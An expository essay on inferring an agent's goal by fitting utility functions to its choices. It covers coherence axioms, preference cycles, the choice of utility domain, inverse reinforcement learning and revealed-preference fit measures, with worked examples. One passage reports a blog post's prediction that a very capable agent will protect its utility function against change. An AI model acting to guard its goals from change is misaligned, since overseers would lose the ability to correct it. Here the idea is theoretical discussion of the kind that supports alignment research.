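# Defining an agent's goal by fitting a utility function to its actions, and what happens when the actions are not coherent

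## Two ways to say what an agent's goal is

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm, or a chess program. Decision theorists usually describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options the agent prefers. If an engineer built the agent around such a function, anyone with access to the design can look it up. Most agents weren't built that way. A mouse seems to want cheese and to avoid the cat, but an observer can't look up its utility function and must infer its goal mainly from what it does. An agent's actions are not always coherent, though, as when a person turns down dessert at noon and raids the fridge at midnight.

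There are two proposals for what "the agent's goal" should mean when the agent's actions are not coherent. Under the first, the goal is the utility function that best accounts for the agent's actions, even if the fit is imperfect. Under the second, an agent has a goal only if its behaviour serves a single coherent aim that people could recognise and put into words. Both rely on tools from decision theory.

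### Utility, chance and policies

An outcome is a state of the world that results from action, described without the actions that led to it. Actions seldom lead to one outcome for certain, so an agent has to weigh chances. The standard way to do this is to maximise expected utility, as described in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The agent assigns a value to each outcome, estimates how probable each outcome is under each available action, and takes the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability.

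Suppose a delivery drone values an on-time delivery at 10, a late one at 8 and a lost parcel at 0. The short route arrives on time with probability 0.7 and loses the parcel otherwise, for an expected utility of 7. The long route always arrives late, for an expected utility of 8, so the drone takes the long route. If it valued a late delivery at 6, it would take the short route.

Most agents act more than once. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, describes such an agent's activity as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and then acts. Its history is everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy is the rule that gives its next action, or the probability of each possible action, after every possible history. A trajectory is a complete run from first step to last, including the states of the world that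 the agent never observes. The agent also has a world-model, its account of how the world produces observations and how actions change the world. A policy and a world-model together assign a probability to every trajectory, and an agent that maximises expected utility adopts the policy with the highest average utility under those probabilities.

Two features of this setup matter when inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. First, a policy also covers histories that never happen, which an observer cannot see. Second, the probabilities are the agent's own. In Levine's example, a pizza drone's map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic even though nothing is wrong with its goal.

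### Coherence, and a cycle that breaks it

The classical justification for using numbers to represent what an agent wants is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. The theorem starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over a fixed list of outcomes, and assumes that these preferences satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
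- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N. Its preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: tiny changes in probability do not produce abrupt reversals. An agent that prefers a concert to a film still prefers the concert when it comes with some sufficiently minute chance of a broken leg.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. If the agent prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers "heads tea, tails juice" to "heads coffee, tails juice".

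If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$ exactly when

$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

where $L(\omega)$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $\omega$. The function is unique up to replacing $u$ by $au+b$ with $a$ positive, which means that only the scale and the zero point are free, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

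Suppose an agent's best of three outcomes has utility 1 and its worst has utility 0. To find the utility of the middle outcome, we can offer the agent a choice between that outcome for certain and a lottery between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the lottery gives a 0.75 chance of the best, the middle outcome has utility 0.75. The scale is arbitrary, so utilities of 107, 82 and 7 would represent the same preferences, with the middle outcome still three quarters of the way from worst to best. If the agent only ever chooses between certain outcomes, its choices show how it ranks them, but not how far apart their utilities are.

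The theorem is about a complete set of preferences. It gives no method for inferring those preferences from a few actions. The agent doesn't have to do any arithmetic, only behave as if it did. The theorem also puts few restrictions on what counts as an outcome, and this freedom matters a great deal. Levine mentions whole trajectories as one possible set of outcomes.

AI Impacts uses "coherent" for an agent that adheres to the axioms. Applied to behaviour, this means that choices are coherent if a single utility function over a stated set of outcomes would explain all of them without error. The smallest failure needs three options. If an agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, a utility function that explains all three choices must have $u(A) > u(B)$, $u(B) > u(C)$ and $u(C) > u(A)$, which would make $u(A)$ greater than itself. No utility function can satisfy this as long as the options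 are described only as A, B and C, without finer detail.

A utility function can still fit these choices if it gives A, B and C the same utility, since an indifferent agent could pick any of them. But an indifferent agent would not pay to swap one for another. Suppose the agent starts with B and pays a cent to swap it for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. It has B again and is three cents poorer. Levine uses this kind of loss to argue that competition may eliminate agents with cyclic preferences and favour those that look like maximisers. AI Impacts concludes that such arguments suggest some pressure towards coherence if an agent is at least slightly goal-directed to begin with, but do not show that advanced AI systems must be coherent. We therefore can't assume that incoherent agents will disappear, and a definition of "goal" has to account for them.

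### The two proposals

The fitting proposal defines an agent's goal as the utility function that best accounts for its actions, according to a chosen scoring procedure. The function doesn't have to match every action, just as a line fitted to scattered points doesn't have to pass through all of them. So an agent can have a goal even if it makes a few foolish choices. The method only requires observing the agent's actions, so it applies to a mouse as well as a program. The goal can also be defined as what the fit approaches as computing power grows. This could be the agent's computing power, in the hope that it makes fewer mistakes with more thinking, or the fitter's, in the hope that a longer search finds a better account.

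Several research programmes supply parts of this proposal. Levine describes inverse reinforcement learning, a subfield that tries to deduce from behaviour the utility function an agent is effectively maximising. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) builds on an earlier definition of an "as-if agent", a system whose effects on its surroundings are "roughly rational decisions under some formal theory of rationality". The word "roughly" allows for imperfect fit. (The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.) *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning into a formal measure of how goal-directed a system is, relative to either one known utility function or a whole class of candidates. The fitting proposal goes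 further than inferring a utility function or grading behaviour against one, because it defines an agent's goal as the utility function that best fits its actions.

The rival proposal restricts the word "goal", partly by requiring coherence. In a reply to a comment on *contra strong coherence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its author comes close to advocating this requirement. The reply contrasts choosing whatever maximises the expected value of "a simple unitary utility function" with running on heuristics that particular situations trigger and that past reinforcement has shaped. The author thinks these lead to quite different predictions, especially in extreme conditions, and is unsure about calling what humans do "goal directed" at all. Withholding the word from humans is a serious drawback, since most of us got the idea of a goal from people, but it lets the word pick out one kind of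 decision-making instead of covering every kind.

The author asks for one simple function, which need not be one that people would recognise. The full rival proposal also requires the goal to be stateable, so that someone could say "it is trying to win the game" without listing the move it makes in every position. Under the fitting proposal, we still have to find a goal for the agent that cycles through A, B and C, whereas under the stateable-goal proposal we can say that the agent has no goal as far as these three options go.

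### What "well defined" can demand

The question of whether a fitted utility function is well defined conflates four requirements: existence, uniqueness, independence from the fitter's arbitrary choices, and convergence. A procedure can meet some of these but not others.

Existence means that the procedure selects at least one utility function. A procedure that accepts only exact fits selects none for the cycling agent. Tolerating error fixes this, but the procedure can then select none for an agent whose choices are perfectly consistent. Suppose the procedure assumes that the agent picks A over B with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the utility of A minus the utility of B, and the agent has picked A every time. If $d$ is 2, each pick has a probability of 0.88, and if $d$ is 5, the probability is 0.993. A larger $d$ always fits the choices better, so no utility function fits them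 best.

A procedure may instead select more than one utility function. Differences of scale and zero point are harmless, and a uniqueness requirement should allow them. The cycling agent produces a worse kind of tie. If the procedure counts errors, the ranking A, B, C gets two of the three choices right, and so do B, C, A and C, A, B. These rankings disagree about which option the agent likes best, which is the main thing anyone wanted to know. Beliefs are a second source of ties. The drone that leaves a pizza on the highway may have a decent goal and a bad map, or a good map and a strange goal. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world-model with a goal, so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. Recovering the beliefs is easier when the goal is already known, though here it is not. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan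 Richens and Tom Everitt for agents with a known utility function that respond nearly optimally across a large family of changes to their environment. For almost all the simple decision problems the theorem covers, such an agent's behaviour determines an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment relevant to its utility, and the model is exact if the agent responds perfectly.

The fitter also has to decide which situations count as evidence. Levine considers a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets colder, the thermostat runs the air conditioner more, which makes the room colder still. A fitter who looks only at normal wiring would say that the thermostat's goal is a warm room, while one who includes the rewired case has to say something else. The fitter also chooses the mathematical form a goal can take. *Formalising the intentional stance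 1* replaces utility theory with the assumption that the agent tries to make a goal event as probable as possible, which amounts to a utility of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Levine presents alongside the utility view, the goal is a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive, and the agent also values information for its own sake. Suppose an animal keeps climbing a hill to look around. A fitter with a utility function over outcomes must find some later benefit that the view provides, while one who uses active inference can attribute the climbing to the value of information and leave the goal unchanged. If the two fitters name different goals and nothing about the animal settles which form is right, the goal each one names depends partly on the form they chose.

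Convergence matters only to definitions that appeal to a limit. An agent that favours A after an hour's thought, B after two hours and A again after three, and keeps alternating, never settles, however well a utility function fits its choices at each stage. Levine gives an example of estimates that do converge, a result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel about agents that generalise across many multi-step goals. An algorithm can extract from such an agent's policy the probabilities with which actions change the environment. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for goals that chain together $n$ sub-goals, so chaining four times as many halves it. But those estimates converge on quantities that the environment fixes. Successive fitted utility functions have no such fixed quantity to converge on unless the agent has a goal apart from the fit, and the appeal of fitting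 was that it didn't require one.

A definition can meet all four demands and still be empty. Suppose each agent's utility function awards 1 if the agent does exactly what it actually does, and 0 otherwise. One such function exists for every agent, the rule leaves little to decide for whoever fits the function, and it involves no limit. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay on whether any level of intelligence can go with any goal, relies on the fact that any agent that makes finitely many decisions counts as maximising some utility function. A rock counts too, if lying still is a decision. Such a function is useless for prediction, because the behaviour must be known before the function can be written down. Levine wants definitions precise enough to measure a system's goals "or lack thereof", and accepts that calculators and compilers have no goals of their own.

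The stateable-goal proposal is stricter, but that alone does not resolve this worry. A falling stone's motion fits a single coherent goal, getting as low as possible, which is easy to state.

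## What the utility function is defined over

Anyone who fits a utility function to an agent's actions must first choose the function's domain, the set of things it assigns numbers to. A function over outcomes rates states of the world, a function over transitions rates moves from one state to another, and a function over histories rates whole records of what the agent has observed and done.

When a woman walks to the park, a utility function over outcomes can only assign her being there a higher or lower value than her being somewhere else. A function over transitions can assign a high value to walking there from her office and a low value to walking there from home, although both walks end in the same place. A function over histories can make the value of today's walk depend on whether she also went on Tuesday.

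We can rewrite a utility function over outcomes as one over transitions that doesn't depend on the starting point, and a function over transitions as one over histories that depends only on the last transition. A richer domain therefore preserves every fit from a poorer one and may add more, and with histories as the domain, we can fit a utility function to every policy.

### A utility function for every policy

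Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, explains how to construct one. Shah, an AI safety researcher, is arguing against the idea that an agent must have goals simply because it is intelligent. Suppose we know an agent's entire policy, so that for every history $h$ we know which action it would take. We then define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

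One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose that at each step it can either twitch or lie still, and that twitching scores 1 and lying still scores 0, whatever the history. Over three steps the robot collects 3 points, while a robot that lies still even once collects at most 2, so the twitching robot maximises $U$. The recipe doesn't depend on twitching, so it also works for an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", or one that follows a table of randomly generated actions.

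Shah notes that the construction is not new. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar one to show that a suitable reward function exists for training an AI system. A reward function gives the agent a number as it goes along, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible. In the paper, the system is rewarded every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves as intended. If that set isn't empty, a system that maximises this reward behaves as intended with probability 1. The paper only needed to show that such a function exists, and it treats whether anyone could learn the function from a reasonable amount of data as a separate problem.

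The two versions differ when the length of the run depends on what the agent does. Suppose three twitches in a row at the start will shake the robot's battery loose and end the run, but lying still at the first step lets the battery settle, after which the robot can run for ten steps. A robot that always twitches collects 3 points under $U$. A robot that lies still once and then twitches nine times collects 9, because $U$ gives a point for each step that follows the policy, even after a lapse. So constant twitching no longer maximises $U$. The rule from Leike and colleagues fixes this if we take the set to be the histories that constant twitching produces. After one lapse, no later history belongs to the set, so the second robot collects nothing. Shah's version already works for runs of a fixed length, and this fix extends the construction to runs whose length depends on the agent's actions.

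If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two actions' utilities, so tossing is optimal only if the actions have equal utility. $U$ can assign 1 to both, but an agent that always takes the first action would then fit $U$ equally well. If an agent has some chance of taking each possible action after every history, $U$ assigns 1 to all of these actions.

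The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't rule any of this out. Most of them concern lotteries, and Shah points out that if every action has a known result, the axioms require only that preferences be transitive. An observer sees the agent end up with one history, and can rank it above all the others without creating a cycle. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a blog post that largely agrees with Shah, adds that the theorem covers an agent's preferences at a single moment, between outcomes of which only one will happen. To call behaviour over time incoherent, we need an extra rule for when two choices at different times are choices between the same things. If the options are whole histories, they never are, because every history available at the second choice already includes the first.

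Like any function with the behaviour written into it, $U$ predicts nothing. Suppose an observer watches the robot for ten steps. Even if the robot receives no observations, there are 1,023 different histories after which it might have to choose in that time, and the observer sees it choose after only ten of them. The robot could take either of two actions after each of the other 1,013, so $2^{1013}$ different policies fit everything the observer saw, each with its own version of $U$. One forum commenter called this the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

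Shah concludes that an agent isn't necessarily goal-directed just because we can model it as maximising some utility function, since we can model every agent that way. He does expect an agent to have goals if it contains an explicit utility function and maximises it, because a function that someone can write into a machine has to be fairly simple. We could exclude $U$ by penalising complicated functions or by changing the utility function's domain.

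### The machine that goes round in circles

Two commenters on a forum once argued about a machine with only three internal states. From A it moves to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. The first commenter said that the machine's choices depend only on its internal state but don't maximise any function of that state. The second replied with a utility function that fits every move:

| Current state | Utility of A next | Utility of B next | Utility of C next |
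|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both commenters were right, because they meant different kinds of function. The first meant a function over outcomes, which gives each of the three states one number. No such function can make utility increase with every move around a circle. The second commenter's table is a function over transitions, with nine numbers, one for each pair of current and next state. State B has no single value in this table, since its value is 1 when the machine is in A and 0 when the machine is already in B.

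We could also read the table as three utility functions over outcomes, with the machine switching to a new one every time it moves. *Coherent behaviour in the real world* observes that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, and mentions blackmail and brain damage as ways to lose one. It predicts that a very capable agent will protect its utility function, because the better an agent is at getting what it wants, the more it loses if its wants change. But if we allow a change at every step, we can explain the circuit and keep outcomes as the domain, so when we choose a domain we also have to decide whether one function must cover the whole period.

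A utility function over transitions still can't explain some behaviour as a preference. Suppose a machine goes from A to B on its first visit to A, from A to C on its second, and keeps alternating, returning to A each time. The top row of a table like the one above would have to rank B over C on odd visits and C over B on even ones, but its values are the same on every visit. It can give B and C equal utility, but then neither choice reflects a preference. Including the utility of later transitions doesn't help if the machine runs forever, because its prospects from A are then the same on every visit. A utility function over histories can explain the alternation because it can depend on the number of earlier visits.

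The next table shows which domains allow a strict fit, in which the chosen option always has higher utility than the rejected ones.

| Behaviour | Outcomes | Transitions | Histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to C from anywhere and stays there | yes | yes | yes |
| Goes from A to B to C to A | no | yes | yes |
| Leaves A for B and C by turns | no | no | yes |

The alternating machine must keep some record of whether its last trip was to B or to C. If the fitter counts that record as part of the state, "A after a trip to B" and "A after a trip to C" become different states, and a utility function over transitions fits after all. So we have to specify how finely we describe a state, as well as whether the function is defined over outcomes, transitions or histories.

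The problem with the three-state machine also arises with a traveller who plans ahead. In an example from *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, someone pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. If we rate complete histories, this person may just like round trips. If we rate cities, we have to allow for a traveller going somewhere dull because it leads somewhere better. The post does this with the Bellman equation, which sets the total value of being in a state equal to a fixed amount for that state plus the expected value of the best course of action from there.

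Even with this allowance, no utility function over cities fits the circuit. At least one of the three cities must have the highest fixed amount. Once there, the traveller can stay for free and receive that amount at every step, while leaving costs $50 and leads only to cities that are no better. So a traveller who values money and is free to stay would never complete the circuit. The traveller is incoherent if utility is defined over cities, but if it is defined over histories, the same actions fit a harmless preference for going round in a loop.

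### One function that fits everyone

The argument about the traveller assumed that the traveller values money. Without some such assumption, a utility function over outcomes also fits the circuit, because it can give every outcome the same value. This problem is familiar in inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out to recover a reward function from behaviour they assume to be optimal. Their main difficulty is that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal, which they call degeneracy.

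A constant reward function fits any behaviour. Suppose every state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and each step's reward counts for nine tenths as much as the one before. Whatever the agent does, its total is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so every policy is optimal. The constant function therefore fits a mouse that runs towards the cat as well as one that runs towards the cheese.

The constant function fits every agent because it makes every policy optimal, whereas Shah's $U$ has to be constructed separately for each agent because it makes one policy optimal and assigns lower utility to any departure from it. We learn nothing about what the agent wants from either function.

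A utility function that is constant over money as well as over A, B and C fits even the agent that pays for its swaps. The payments rule out indifference only if we assume the agent cares about cents. For the same reason, the $50 fares in the travel example stand for whatever the agent values.

Ng and Russell rule out degenerate answers by preferring a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse policies. A constant function doesn't separate them at all. But if rewards could depend on whole histories and had to lie between 0 and 1, this preference would select a contrived function, the repaired version of Shah's construction. It assigns 1 at every step until the agent first departs from the observed policy, and 0 forever after. Ng and Russell avoid this because they attach rewards to states.

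If we set ties aside, a utility function over histories can be fitted to any behaviour, so saying that an agent has one rules nothing out. A utility function over outcomes does rule something out, because it can't be fitted to an agent that cycles through outcomes. Behaviour is therefore incoherent only relative to a domain. Two people can agree about everything an agent does and still disagree about whether its choices are coherent, because they are using different domains.

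### Why not allow only outcomes?

An obvious reply is to require that utility be defined over outcomes. When we ask what an agent's goal is, we usually want to know what it is trying to bring about. A function over outcomes also applies to new situations. If a mouse values being near cheese, we can predict where it will go when someone moves the cheese, whereas $U$ gives no prediction until we have seen the mouse go there. Defenders of this restriction add that both evolution and the training of AI systems tend to select for results.

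These are reasons to define an agent's utility over outcomes, but no coherence theorem requires it, as Shah and *Coherent behaviour in the real world* point out. Restricting utility to outcomes also rules out some sensible goals. The 2019 post gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether she has succeeded, because in year 800 there may be no record of who read the book in year 300, or someone may have forged the record. If we defined her utility over the records alone, we would give her a different goal, since forged records would then satisfy her as much as real readers.

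The post credits Shah with a similar example, a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. He wouldn't be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Another example is a service that must finish within set time and resource limits, since both limits apply to the whole job rather than to its final state.

Some people also care about their own acts. A person who refuses to lie may accept a worse result to avoid telling a lie herself. *General purpose intelligence* translates many duty-based moral systems into a utility function that gives 1 if the agent always makes the correct decision and 0 otherwise. This function closely resembles Shah's $U$, with "correct" in place of "whatever the agent in fact does". The difference matters a great deal because we can work out what it would be correct to do without first watching the agent,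 and we can find that the agent has failed to do it. A ban on functions over histories excludes both the empty function and the moral one.

Even if we accept that loss, it is hard to keep the past out of an outcome. After the round trip the traveller is back in San Francisco, but is a little older and remembers San Jose and Berkeley. If we describe the world in full, this is a new state, and no state ever recurs. A function over states can then fit the circuit as easily as a function over histories can, by assigning its highest value to "San Francisco with memories of a round trip". If we leave memories out of the description, we misjudge an agent that leaves a good place for a bad one, learns something useful there, and comes back, because its trip seems to have achieved nothing.

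In practice, we ignore differences between outcomes that seem trivial to us. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though the second time they also remember refusing. We also don't usually treat two outcomes as different because a television showed a different pattern of static. But the axioms allow an agent to care a great deal about static, so anyone who leaves it out has assumed something about what the agent values before fitting the utility function.

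A fitted utility function over outcomes can be informative only if the description treats some situations as the same and others as different. If we count every difference, no two choices are ever alike, and every agent has a strict fit. Ignoring every difference leaves only one outcome, so every utility function is constant and every agent fits as a tie.

*Coherent behaviour in the real world* takes this as a reason to give up on formal coherence as a way of predicting behaviour. Coherence would have to be relative to the features that humans consider important, minus any that extend over time, and the post's author thinks the standard arguments no longer apply once we say that. The author prefers Shah's looser notion of goal-directedness, which is openly subjective and allows goals such as the thousand-year book. (In a later note, the author is no longer confident that the post's formal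 definitions are useful, but stands by its broad thrust.)

The fitting proposal is meant to find an agent's goal from its actions, but the traveller's actions don't determine whether the utility function should rate cities, journeys or cities with memories. If we say by convention that it rates only cities, no utility function explains all three paid trips, and we have to decide which trip to treat as the mistake.

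## Choosing the best fit when the choices conflict

Economists make this kind of decision when they study shopping data. A shopper's purchases often conflict, so an economist who wants to know what the shopper likes has to treat some purchases as mistakes. The outcomes here are bundles of goods, such as four apples and four pears, and a bundle counts as the same outcome whatever the shopper bought before.

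### Purchases that fit exactly

Suppose apples cost \$2 each and pears \$1, and a shopper buys 4 apples and 4 pears for \$12. She could have had 2 apples and 4 pears for \$8, so her purchase reveals that she prefers the bundle she bought. A week later apples cost \$1 and pears \$2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears for \$10. This doesn't conflict with her first purchase, because 4 apples and 4 pears would now have cost \$12, more than she spent.

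Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey the theory behind this reasoning in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over any bundle that cost no more, and a strict preference over any that cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles, which are chains of purchases in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is revealed strictly preferred to the first.

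Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. "Increasing" means that more is better, which excludes the constant function that would otherwise fit everyone. The theorem also comes with a recipe for the function. For each purchase $t$, with bundle $x^t$ and prices $p^t$, we look for a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ such that, for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,

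$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t\cdot(x^s - x^t).$$

Here $u^t$ is the utility of the bundle she bought, $\lambda^t$ is what an extra dollar was worth to her at the time, and $p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t)$ is how much more the other bundle would have cost. So the other bundle can't be better by more than the extra money was worth. If the purchases satisfy GARP, such numbers exist, and a computer can find them easily. The utility of any bundle $x$ is then the smallest of the values $u^t+\lambda^t p^t\cdot(x-x^t)$. For our shopper, one solution for $a$ apples and $b$ pears is

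$$U(a,b)=\min(2a+b-8,\; 2a+4b-20).$$

This gives her first bundle a utility of 4 and her second a utility of 0. No bundle within her \$12 in the first week scores above 4, and none within her \$10 in the second week scores above 0, so $U$ explains both purchases.

Many other functions fit the purchases too. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) notes that any increasing transformation of $U$ fits equally well, so the purchases show at most a ranking of bundles. The ranking also has gaps. According to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), if the purchases don't reveal a preference between two bundles, even through a chain of others, we can always find one fitting preference that ranks the first bundle higher and another that ranks the second higher. The recipe also produces a function with diminishing returns, whether or not the shopper has them. *New developments in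 revealed preference theory* (2019) points out that purchases can't test this assumption separately, because any purchases that fit a much weaker assumption also fit a function with diminishing returns.

Even when an agent's choices never conflict, more data may not narrow the fit to a single utility function. In *Utility theory front to back*, Cox, Hobson and Obłój (2012) consider an investor who has no risky investments available and whose spending over time is known for every possible starting wealth. Infinitely many utility functions produce that same spending. Under one of them she becomes more averse to risk as her consumption rises, and under another she becomes less averse.

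### What counts as an error

Suppose that in the second week the shopper buys 2 apples and 5 pears for \$12. She could have bought 4 apples and 4 pears for the same \$12, so she must like the new bundle at least as much. But in the first week the new bundle would have cost \$9, and she paid \$12 for 4 apples and 4 pears instead. These purchases violate GARP, and no continuous, increasing utility function explains both.

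To choose the best fit, we need a measure of how badly a utility function fits the choices. Economists have proposed several. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) and *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) compare them.

- Afriat's efficiency index measures wasted money. We shrink every budget by the same percentage, which removes some comparisons, until the remaining ones no longer conflict. The smallest percentage that works is the score.
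- Varian's index lets the percentage differ from one purchase to the next and combines the results, for instance by adding them up.
- The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest number of choices we have to discard so that one utility function explains the rest.
- The money pump index measures how much a trader could extract from the shopper's cycles. Had our shopper bought her two bundles in the opposite order, she would have had the same fruit for \$21 instead of \$24, so her cycle is worth \$3.
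- Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index looks at each choice and counts the rejected options that the utility function ranks above the chosen one. It then adds up these counts over all the choices.

The first three are closely related. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) treats them as different ways of combining the efficiencies of individual purchases. Afriat's index depends only on the worst purchase, Varian's can add them all up, and Houtman–Maks counts the purchases that need any allowance. Unlike the others, the money pump index grades the choices without selecting a utility function. The minimum cost index in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) also does this. It is the cost of the cheapest set of revealed preferences whose removal breaks every cycle.

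Outside economics, a common method is logistic likelihood, called the Bradley–Terry model when the choices are between pairs. It uses the earlier formula, $1/(1+e^{-d})$, to convert each difference in utility, $d$, into a probability of choice, then selects the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. An error is then a choice that is improbable under the fitted utilities, so choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal options hardly counts as one.

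Measures based on money and measures based on counting can rank the same preferences differently. Suppose a diner with \$10 chooses a \$4 soup on seven evenings and an \$8 steak on three. If she prefers the soup, her three steak dinners are errors, and we would have to ignore about 60% of her money each time to make the soup unaffordable. If she prefers the steak, her seven soup dinners are errors, at about 20% each. Varian's index adds up the percentages, giving 180 if she prefers the soup and 140 if she prefers the steak, so it ranks the steak first. Afriat's index uses only the largest error, 60% against 20%, and also ranks the steak first. Houtman–Maks and the swaps index count three errors against seven and rank the soup first. As Apesteguia and Ballester point out, the price-based indices depend on prices, which may not match the agent's preferences.

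Many agents, such as mice, don't face prices and so have no budget for Afriat's index to shrink. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024), which applies Afriat's approach to survey design, uses Houtman–Maks for a similar reason. Afriat's index shrinks budgets towards a fixed point, and in that setting the researchers would have had to choose the point.

### When there is no best fit

Chen and colleagues prove that, for most of these measures, no utility function gets the lowest score when purchases conflict and the function only has to be continuous and increasing.

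By Afriat's index, no utility function is the best fit to the shopper's two conflicting purchases. If a function rates 2 apples and 5 pears at least as highly as 4 apples and 4 pears, she wasted 25% of her money in the first week, because she spent \$12 when a \$9 bundle would have been at least as good. If the function rates 4 apples and 4 pears higher, she wasted money in the second week instead, because she could have bought slightly less than 4 of each for slightly under \$12 and been at least as well off. How much she wasted then depends on how much higher the function rates that bundle. We can choose a function that makes the waste as small as we like but never zero, so for every function there is another that fits slightly better.

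Chen and colleagues show that Varian's index and the swaps index have no best fit whenever the purchases violate GARP, and that Afriat's has one only in rare cases. Houtman–Maks always has one, because it counts whole choices and a count can't keep getting smaller forever. But for our shopper, discarding either purchase gives the best score, so the best fits disagree about which bundle she likes more. The score can also jump. If her first bundle had contained 3.997 apples and 4.007 pears, it would have cost about a cent more than she spent in the second week, which would have removed the conflict and lowered the score from 1 to 0. No measure can avoid both problems. For continuous, increasing utility functions, Chen and colleagues prove that a measure can't both change smoothly with the data and give a perfect score only to data that fit exactly.

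We can ensure that a best fit exists by assuming more about the shopper, which leaves fewer utility functions to choose from. Chen and colleagues show that a suitable measure has a best fit if we assume, for example, that doubling two bundles never changes which one the shopper prefers.

Conflicts of this kind are common in real shopping. Chen and colleagues used supermarket scanner records of about 2.6 million purchases by 2,500 American households over two years. They sorted non-alcoholic drinks into soda and everything else, grouped purchases into two-week periods, and kept 267 households that bought enough soda and were at least moderately consistent. Each household had 39 to 52 periods. Only 16 households, or 6%, satisfied GARP. For the other 94%, many of the standard measures have no best-fitting utility function. The households' consistency rankings also depended on the measure used.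 The rank correlation between Afriat's and Varian's indices was 0.92, but Houtman–Maks correlated with them at only 0.44 and 0.64.

Chen and colleagues propose a more modest way to use the fit. In their definition, a household robustly prefers one bundle to another if every utility function above some level of fit ranks the first bundle higher. They asked how much more of the other drinks would compensate a household for losing a quarter of its soda. Under Varian's index, the median household needs at least 10% more, and 63% more is enough. Between those figures, neither bundle is robustly preferred. At 40% more, about half the households have no robust preference either way. The answers were similar for all three indices, so the choice of index mattered less for this question than for ranking the households. However, the resulting goal leaves some pairs of bundles unranked, and the researchers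 had already removed a few of the least consistent households.

### Two favourites from the same choices

When an agent chooses from a short list of options, a best fit always exists, because there are only finitely many rankings to compare. Suppose we offer an agent each pair from A, B and C 20 times. It picks A over B 12 times, B over C 18 times and C over A 11 times.

Every ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities. Going against the majority for C over A adds the fewest contradicted choices, because the agent favoured C by only 11 to 9. The table shows how many choices each ranking contradicts.

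| Ranking | A against B | B against C | C against A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 | 2 | 11 | 21 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 2 | 9 | 23 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 2 | 11 | 25 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 18 | 9 | 35 |
| A, C, B | 8 | 18 | 11 | 37 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 18 | 9 | 39 |

So the ranking A, B, C contradicts the fewest choices. Houtman–Maks and the swaps index both select it, since they are the same measure when every choice is between two options.

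Logistic fitting ranks B first, with utilities of about 0.91 for B, 0.56 for A and 0 for C. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. B won 26 of its 40 trials, A won 21 and C won 13. B's 18 wins over C raise its utility above A's, so the model predicts that B will usually beat A, even though A won most of the trials between them.

The agent's favorite option is A according to one procedure and B according to the other. More data of the same kind won't resolve this disagreement. If we run 20,000 trials per pair and the agent keeps choosing in the same proportions, each procedure will produce the same answer as before, with less statistical uncertainty.

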